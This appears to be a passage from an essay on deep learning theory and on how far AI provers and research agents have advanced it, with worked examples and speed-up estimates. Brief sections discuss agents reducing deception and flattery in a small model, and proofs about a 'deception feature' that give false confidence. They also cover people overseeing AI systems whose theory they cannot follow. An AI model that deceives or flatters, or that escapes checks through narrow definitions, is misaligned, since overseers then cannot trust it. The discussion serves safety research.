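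Experiments mostly came first. Researchers observed the edge of stability, grokking, scaling laws and neural collapse before they had theories of them. In neural collapse, a classifier's last hidden layer gathers the examples of each class into a tight cluster, and the clusters are evenly spaced. Papyan and co-workers reported it in 2020, and theorists explained it the following year.

An explanation that comes after the observation can still be good evidence for a theory. In 1915 Einstein accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. This was strong evidence for his theory because it had no constants he could adjust to fit the drift. The central flow does well by that standard, since the size of the swings follows from the equation and Cohen and colleagues could check it against the network. The derivation of the circles is somewhat weaker evidence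 because Morwani and co-workers already knew the answer when they chose a network and a measure of weight size for which they could solve the problem.

Theorists have also made some predictions before experiments confirmed them. In 2017, Goh published a formula for the sharpness above which a common form of momentum becomes unstable. The threshold is (2 + 2β)/η, where η is the learning rate and β sets how much of each step carries over into the next. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, it is 380. Four years later, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of networks trained with momentum levels off at the value the formula gives.

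Another prediction follows from a symmetry. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a, and replaces negative totals with zero. While the unit is active, its output depends on the weights only through their product aw. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes w² and a² at the same rate, so w² − a² stays constant. If w starts at 2 and a at 1, the difference is 3 throughout training. Theorists first found such conserved quantities in linear networks. They later used symmetries to find more in nonlinear networks and to predict how these quantities slowly change during ordinary training with small batches.

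The table lists these predictions with others that theorists calculated without fitting them to the result they were tested against, whichever came first:

| Predicted quantity | What theorists needed to know |
|---|---|
| Sharpness at which training with momentum levels off | Learning rate and momentum |
| Conserved differences between squared weights | Design of the network |
| How the best learning rate changes with width | Design of the network and the optimizer |
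| Size of the swings at the edge of stability | Gradients of the loss and the sharpness during training |
| Scaling exponents for two collections of text | Statistics of the text, partly estimated with a trained model |
| When a Bayesian learner switches from a pentagon to a hexagon | The whole task and its possible solutions |

The first three predictions need no information about the data. The next two depend on the data but describe swings and average losses. Only the last concerns what the network represents, and it applies to a network with 18 parameters. Nobody has yet predicted a feature of a network trained on photographs or text and then looked inside the network to find it.

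## What have AI provers done for learning theory so far?

By late 2026, AI systems had helped theorists prove a few new theorems about learning, and one had designed search algorithms along with machine-checked guarantees. Most of the theorems belong to classical learning theory, the study of how many examples a learner needs when the source of the data could be anything. None of the well-documented cases concerns a trained deep network.

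### Proofs in English and proofs in Lean

Some AI systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical English, which a person or another AI system then has to check. Even strong models can miss errors. Liu reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that three leading models found no error in a number theory manuscript after 12 rounds of review, but a specialized checking system called OSVerify then found one. Liu works on such systems and selected the example, so it doesn't show how often these systems succeed.

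Other AI systems write proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them. This catches errors in the argument but not in the choice of statement. Suppose someone wants a generalization bound for trained networks but writes a statement in which the function is fixed before the data are drawn. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a short, correct proof, and Lean accepts it, but the theorem doesn't cover training. In September 2026, mathematicians disputed whether the Lean statement in an OpenAI proof about fluid flow matched the claim in English.

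AI systems now do mathematics at a high but uneven level. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their current research. Experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October the company announced 722 manuscripts from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean proof might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of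 a sign error and revised fourteen others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

### Three weeks with an error-prone colleague

In the summer of 2025, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, who study the theory of machine learning, used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks. They say in Amazon Science's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* that the paper would normally have taken months.

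The paper concerns a network of learners, each fitting a linear formula to the same dataset but seeing only some of the features. Kearns and Roth believed that in a long enough chain of learners that together see every feature, some learner would quickly approach the best possible linear formula. They gave the AI this statement and the main idea of the proof, which is that the error never rises along the chain. If the error starts at 1, it can't fall by 0.01 more than 100 times. A chain of 10,000 learners must therefore contain a stretch of nearly 100 in which no step reduces the error by that much. In such a stretch, no learner finds much in its own features that the others have missed.

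The AI turned this sketch into precise definitions, statements and proofs. It also proved a simple lemma that Kearns and Roth had not known, which shortened their argument. But only about three-quarters of its proofs were correct, and they had to find the mistakes themselves. If a result needs ten lemmas and each proof has an independent 75 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 6 per cent. They could often repair a proof by pointing out the error, but errors they missed tended to lead to dead ends.

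Kearns and Roth add that in more recent papers the AI contributed ideas crucial to the results. They still think the models can't identify what is interesting.

### A conjecture about majority votes

Classical learning theory offers clearer tests because it has many exact statements that nobody has proved. Its standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The simplest version assumes that some function in a known set labels every input correctly, and asks how small an error a learner can guarantee after n examples, whatever the source of the data. Apart from a constant factor, the best possible guarantee is

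error ≤ (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

where d is the VC dimension of the set and δ is the allowed probability of failure. A learner that picks any function that fits the examples can fall short of this. In 2016 Hanneke found a learner that achieves it, but the method and its analysis were complicated.

A much simpler method is to split the examples into three equal parts, train one classifier on each and take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong. If each errs on 10 per cent of inputs and their errors are unrelated, the vote errs on 2.8 per cent, but if they all err on the same inputs, voting doesn't help. In 2024 four theorists conjectured that this method is also optimal. They proved an error bound within a factor of about ln ln(1/δ) of the optimal one, and that factor is only 2.6 when δ is one in a million.

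*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proves the conjecture and describes in detail how AI models contributed. Rawal found the first proof before the models helped simplify the argument. On 8 June 2026, the two theorists gave only the statement of the conjecture to public versions of GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and neither model produced a complete proof.

They then wrote a prompt containing the main ideas of their own proof and removed hints one by one to see how few GPT-5.5 Pro needed. The three that remained were to study how much the mistakes of two classifiers overlap, to express this overlap using the probability that a classifier gets a whole list of test inputs wrong, and to build up that probability one input at a time. With these hints, the model sometimes reconstructed the main argument, and one of its attempts led to the shorter proof that they published.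 They checked and wrote the final version themselves.

The test was informal and covered a single problem, so it is weak evidence about what current models can prove. But it does show what the models lacked in this case, since two of the hints told them which quantities to consider. In the terms used earlier for research programmes, the theorists supplied a small concept and the model could then find a proof.

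### Human definitions, partly machine-made proofs

A few months later a stronger model proved a new theorem without that kind of preparation. *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) studies learners that don't know in advance how their inputs are distributed. Knowing the distribution can reduce the number of labels a learner needs. If photographs fall into two tight clusters and everything in a cluster has the same label, two labelled photographs may be enough. But a learner that relies on clusters does badly if there are none.

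In an earlier paper, Dughmi and Pour called a learner "relatively smart" if it nearly matches every specialized learner whose low error someone could certify from unlabelled inputs alone. They proved that one complicated learner is relatively smart if it gets about m² examples whenever the specialized learner gets m. They left open whether the simplest rule, picking any function in the set that fits the examples, would also work.

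They asked GPT-5.6 Pro to prove that it does. The model found a proof that needed more data by a factor of ln(1/η), where η is the allowed extra error. This factor is about 2.3 when η is 0.1. Further dialogue with the model led to the published proof, which doesn't need the extra data.

The proof uses an observation from the earlier paper. Someone who draws 100 inputs from a random pool of 100,000 has only about a 5 per cent chance of drawing any input twice. When no input repeats, the pool looks just like the original source, so anything certified for the source must nearly hold for the pool too.

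Dughmi and Pour obtained their second result without AI. They showed that m labelled examples are enough if the learner also gets about m² unlabelled ones, although their learner would be extremely slow. Their third result is that no fast learner in a broad class can do the same. They posed the question behind this result and chose the formal definition of "fast". GPT-5.6 helped them adapt a construction from their earlier paper and develop parts of the proof. Several of its suggestions had substantive flaws, which they found and corrected. They rederived everything the model contributed and wrote all the proofs themselves.

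These cases required a lot of human attention. In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) try to reduce it with a system of 23 specialized agents designed mainly for machine learning theory. The system is meant to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper with at most ten human interventions. With ordinary AI tools, in their experience, going from a good idea to a solid manuscript often takes about a thousand prompts, if it is possible at all.

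Some of the agents argue about the plan, and others work on proofs and experiments. The theory and experiment agents share only limited information, because Abdelmoneum and colleagues found that the agents otherwise inherited each other's blind spots. The system can check that a draft has all its parts, but it can't certify that the theorems are correct or new. The contributions Abdelmoneum and colleagues list are all features of the system, so their work isn't yet evidence that AI has advanced the theory.

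### Algorithms with machine-checked guarantees

Lean was central to *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026). Lehre built a pipeline in which a language model designs a search algorithm and proves how fast it is. These algorithms look for the best solution to a problem by trying candidates and learning only how good each one is. They belong to the study of evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions through random changes, rather than to deep learning.

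The proofs use a potential function, a number that measures how far the search is from its goal. If the potential starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.01 per trial on average, the search takes at most 100 trials on average. Finding a good potential function is often the hardest part of such a proof.

Lehre supplied the definition of each problem, a library of Lean theorems and a sequence of stages for the model to follow. The model chose the algorithm and the potential function, then had to prove conditions such as these:

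- With probability at least p, a trial lowers the potential by at least ε.
- The probability that a trial raises the potential is at most p/2.
- The probability that a trial raises it by more than ε is smaller still.

Together with some technical conditions, these guarantee that the search takes at most 4/(εp) trials on average, or 4,000 when ε = 0.01 and p = 0.1. When Lean rejected a proof, the model tried again or went back to an earlier stage.

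Of 15 runs on eight kinds of problem, 12 ended with a guarantee that Lean had checked. On one problem of size n, the number of trials the model's algorithm needs grows roughly as n², while a standard evolutionary algorithm needs exponentially many. Without the stages, the model copied the random search it was given as a starting point or left its proofs incomplete.

The results also show why definitions matter even when a computer checks every step. Lehre's framework counts only trials, so an algorithm can do any amount of uncounted computation between them. Only nine of the 12 guarantees grow at a moderate (polynomial) rate with the size of the problem without relying on this uncounted computation. Lean can't detect the loophole, because the proofs are correct under the framework's definition.

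Someone has to define the necessary terms in Lean before AI systems can use it to prove theorems about neural networks. Lehre cites several projects in which people formalized existing results in Lean or similar languages, including convergence rates for some optimization methods and a theorem about which kinds of function deep networks can represent. In 2025 Sonoda and co-workers formalized a generalization bound based on Rademacher complexity in Lean. In 2026 Yuanhe Zhang, Jason Lee and Fanghui Liu added many of the probability theorems that such bounds need. They planned the proofs, and AI agents wrote much of the Lean code. These libraries make it easier to check new bounds on average error, but they don't contain a definition of a feature.

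### Where are the trained networks?

The four cases that produced new theorems divided the work as follows:

| Work | Subject | What people supplied | What the AI supplied | How errors came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Roth, in Amazon Science | Groups of linear learners | Question and proof sketch | Detailed definitions and proofs, one new lemma | The two theorists checked |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | Majority votes | Conjecture and first proof | A shorter argument | The two theorists checked |
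| Dughmi and Pour | Simple and semi-supervised learners | Questions, definitions, one full proof | One proof, parts of another | The two theorists checked |
| Lehre | Search algorithms | Problems, Lean library, stages | Algorithms, potential functions, proofs | Lean checked |

None of these theorems improves a prediction about a real neural network, and the one about majority votes is far from doing so. It bounds the error by 10,000,000 × (d + ln(1/δ))/n. With a VC dimension of only 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is vacuous until there are about 130 million examples. Theorists care more about the formula's form than its constant, which someone could surely reduce. But even a constant of 1 wouldn't help with networks that can fit random labels, because bounds based on VC dimension are vacuous for them.

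Classical learning theory suits AI provers well. Its theorems hold for every source of data, so nobody has to describe photographs or text first, and its central definitions have been exact for decades. This fits the view that theorists trying to predict what networks learn lack statements to prove. Another possible explanation is that theorists who work on PAC learning were quicker to try the models or more willing to report the results. Deep learning theory also has some precise open problems, such as the formula that Wu and colleagues conjectured for how the error of their estimates grows with depth, but none of these cases involved one.

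Lehre's pipeline is a partial exception to the pattern of people supplying the concepts, because the model invented the potential functions. It could do so because the Lean conditions specified exactly what counted as a good potential function. Nobody has written down a comparable test for the features of a network trained on photographs.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's 722 manuscripts include work on neural networks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) lists algebra, number theory, logic, topology and theoretical computer science among their fields, and the last of these could include learning theory. The article also mentions a result about spin glasses, a type of magnetic material. Physicists have used the mathematics of spin glasses to study simple neural networks, but a theorem about the material may have no bearing on trained ones.

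The record is also biased, because most of it consists of what researchers chose to report about their own work. Theorists who get nothing useful from a model rarely write a paper about it. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy did report a failure, but on a theorem they had already proved by other means. Kearns and Roth published their account on the website of a company that sells AI services, and Lehre was evaluating his own pipeline. Some successes may also be missing, since a theorist who got a lemma about neural networks from a chatbot may not have disclosed it.

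Few reports say how many problems the models failed to solve. OpenAI's release is more informative than most, with 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems, or about 9 per cent if each family answers one problem. That figure isn't a success rate, because the company published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A fairer test for deep learning theory would be to first list its open conjectures publicly, then give them all to the same models and publish every attempt.

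## If proofs become cheap, how much faster can the theory move?

Suppose that finding proofs takes up a fraction p of the work in a research programme, and that AI systems make it free. The remaining work still takes 1 − p of the original time, so

speed-up = 1/(1 − p)

If proofs take up 20% of the time spent on a research programme, cutting that time to zero would make the programme move 1.25 times as fast, and a result that would have taken ten years would take eight. If proofs take up 80%, the programme would move five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component will speed up a whole machine.

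Nobody has measured p, the share of time spent on proofs, for deep learning theory, and it must vary widely between projects. Kearns and Roth, in Amazon Science, describe finishing months of work in three weeks. If "months" means three, finding and writing the proofs made up at least 77 per cent of the work, but they started with a question and an outline of the argument. If a theorist spends two years looking for the right definition and three months proving things about it, p is 0.11, and the project would go only 1.13 times as fast even if the proofs took no time.

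The formula assumes that proofs take no time, which is too generous, because someone has to check them, or at least their statements. If p is 0.8 and checking takes a tenth of the time that finding the proofs used to take, the speed-up drops from 5 to 3.6. The formula also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before, but easier proofs might shorten the search for concepts or add work by giving theorists many more results to sort.

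### Testing a definition by its consequences

Theorists often discover that a definition is bad only after a long time working out its consequences. If 20 candidate definitions each take a week to invent and four weeks to work through, trying them all takes 100 weeks. If the derivations took no time, it would take 20 weeks, which is the fivefold speed-up that the formula gives. But a theorist who learns within an hour why one candidate failed may make a better choice of the next. If ten candidates are then enough, the search takes ten weeks and the speed-up is tenfold.

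The classifier that tells boats from buses shows how this might work. Suppose a theorist defines the complexity of a function as the smallest sum of squared weights a network needs to compute it, and conjectures that training always produces the least complex function that fits the data. The conjecture holds for the original classifier when training starts from zero, because its weights of 0.1 and 0.3 have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit the data.

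The theorist then asks an automated prover what the conjecture implies if each weight becomes a product of two:

f = a₁b₁r + a₂b₂ × 3s

As before, r is the shape and s is the background, and the two always agree in the training data. A product of size u has a complexity of at least 2u, because a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal. The rule that uses only shape therefore has a complexity of 2, the shortcut that uses only background has a complexity of 2/3, and every mixture is more complex than the shortcut. According to the conjecture, this network should not use shape at all.

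Next, the prover solves the training equations for small steps. If all four weights start at 0.01, background contributes 99.85 per cent of the output on the training photographs, as the conjecture implies. If they all start at 1, shape contributes 54 per cent and background 46. For a boat on a trailer, the two contributions have opposite signs and shape's is slightly larger, so the answer changes from "bus" to "boat". Both runs use the same network and data, and both fit the data perfectly. A definition that leaves out the starting weights therefore can't be right in general, and the theorist now knows to add them.

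A person could do this algebra in a day. For a measure meant to apply to transformers, a single derivation might take months, so a prover would save much more time. But the theorist still had to think of the definition, and the prover could reject it only because the toy problem specifies the data exactly, including which input represents the background. With photographs, the theorist would have to train some networks to test the definition.

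### Can AI systems do the experiments?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is used to. For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

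Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Instead, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer prose. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind could work, a conclusion the expert called "a huge leap". The AI reviewer built into the setup never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections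 as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table task with GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in much the same way.

This evidence comes from two questions, neither in mathematical theory. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues released much of the underlying material for others to check and plan to test newer models on more papers.

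Agents did much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception or flattery, in a small language model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. For all ten faults studied, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

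Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Agents that started from a human idea also did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

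The agents were efficient but not very original. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one approach from the literature. In two further runs, agents had to satisfy an AI judge of novelty. The two winning methods scored as more novel than the human ideas. However, in open-ended tests, one did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse.

Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that automated search works best when the task is narrow, each trial is short and a program can score the outcome. They warn that academic research, especially theory, is weak on all three. Some experiments in deep learning theory do meet these conditions. For example, an agent could easily measure the sharpness of a thousand networks at different learning rates. But recognizing that a plateau at 2/η deserves a theory is closer to what the agents in the NeurIPS test did badly.

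### Who can tell whether a concept is good?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction within alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and he calls the rest "conceptual". He proposes automating a great deal of the testable research first, then using it to help automate the conceptual research safely.

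A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter wanted to know how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found very different numbers. In such cases, someone has to work out what each number measures before more measurements can help. The disagreement over scaling exponents may be partly the same kind of problem.

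A computer can check a Lean proof, and another laboratory can repeat an experiment, but there is no comparable check for a definition. People judge a definition by the questions it helps them answer, which can take many years. Theorists found a great deal to prove about the neural tangent kernel, and they took about four years to establish how poorly it describes the way real networks improve with more data.

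People may also judge concepts badly without realizing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that automated research on such tasks could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Proofs could make this worse. Suppose a developer proves that a model has no "deception feature", using a definition that covers only half the ways the model deceives people. The proof would be correct, but it would give people false confidence that the model isn't deceptive.

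Mathematicians have traditionally judged new concepts by the theorems that came with them. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives his own career as an example. He made his name by proving the long-standing K(π,1) conjecture for a class of symmetry groups, but he is prouder of two definitions in an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal, one of which was the key to the proof. In his view, solving a famous problem used to show that someone had a new concept, because the two nearly always went together, but with AI they no longer do. He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who observes that people often invent useful objects and terms while solving a problem, whereas AI models "usually just plow ahead".

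Bessis also quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, who thinks that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought and that mathematicians need problems that force them to find new concepts. If he is right, mathematicians may not find a concept if an AI system solves the problem without it. This is less of a risk for deep learning theorists than for pure mathematicians, because they can also judge a concept by its predictions. Engineers adopted μP because it gave them good learning rates, and most of them probably never read the Master Theorem.

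Theorists could make concepts easier to judge by agreeing in advance on what a good one must predict. AI systems might then search for concepts the way the agents searched for training methods, as Lehre's pipeline did on a small scale with potential functions. For instance, they could look for a few numbers that predict a new network's answers before anyone trains it. The search might still find numbers that work only for the networks in the benchmark, and people would have to decide which questions the benchmark should include.

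### Correct theorems about the wrong objects

If proofs become easier to produce, irrelevant theorems will too. Suppose a field goes from 500 papers a year, of which 50 matter, to 50,000, of which 500 matter. It now produces ten times as many papers that matter, but a theorist who reads 100 papers at random finds, on average, one that matters instead of ten.

Kearns and Roth think the main purpose of peer review is to direct researchers' attention, ahead of catching errors. In Amazon Science, they report that submissions to machine learning conferences have grown by large multiples, and that weak papers polished by AI sometimes get surprisingly far before anyone notices. They fear that AI could speed up individual researchers but halt the community's progress. In the short term, they suggest checking for errors automatically so that reviewers can concentrate on what can be learned from a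 result.

Proof checking would catch false theorems, but a correct theorem about the wrong object would pass. Reviewers aren't very consistent at catching those. Kirgis and colleagues recount that in 2014 and in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

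There may also be fewer researchers who can judge which problems are promising, because doctoral students traditionally learn this by struggling through proofs. In Amazon Science, Kearns and Roth suggest that students should still write some papers without AI. They also see a possible benefit if technical skill becomes less scarce, because researchers might then give more credit for choosing good problems and models. That would suit a field whose conferences are said to overvalue long proofs.

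All this makes the speed-up very sensitive to what happens to the rest of the work. Take a programme that spends 20 per cent of its time on proofs, 40 per cent on experiments and 40 per cent on finding and judging concepts (invented shares, for illustration):

| What AI changes | Work left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs become free | 80% | 1.25 |
| Proofs and experiments become free | 40% | 2.5 |
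| The same, and work on concepts halves | 20% | 5 |
| The same, but work on concepts doubles | 80% | 1.25 |

In the last row, proofs and experiments both take no time, but theorists have to sort through so many results that they progress no faster than when only proofs take no time.

### Should theorists leave it to AI?

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before we do, in which case people might as well wait for AI systems to eventually do everything in the table. They reply that theory is already useful and will become more so. They also think AI working in isolation is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI. Finally, they argue that people will need to oversee AI systems for safety, and that a theory people can follow would help them do so.

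*Quick Paper Review* calls this the weakest of their replies to sceptics, largely because the reviewer doubts that present theory is useful. That doubt matters because starting early saves little time by itself. Suppose a theory needs ten years of work at today's pace, and in three years AI systems will do all of the work ten times as fast. Theorists who wait will finish after four years, and those who start now will finish after 3.7. Three years of extra work bring the theory forward by less than four months, so the work needs other benefits to justify it, such as partial results like μP that engineers can use in the meantime.

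The second part of the reply fits the NeurIPS test, in which the agents needed someone to tell them their research design was bad and make them start again. But this part is a forecast about systems that are improving quickly, so two failed papers from the summer of 2026 can't support it for long.

The argument from safety is stronger because it still holds if AI systems find the theory first. A computer can check a Lean proof whether or not anyone understands it, so AI systems might produce a correct theory that nobody can follow. People could use such a theory to oversee an AI system if the theory made testable predictions, such as which requests will draw malicious answers. But unless they understood the theory, they would have trouble noticing if its definition of "malicious" left something out.
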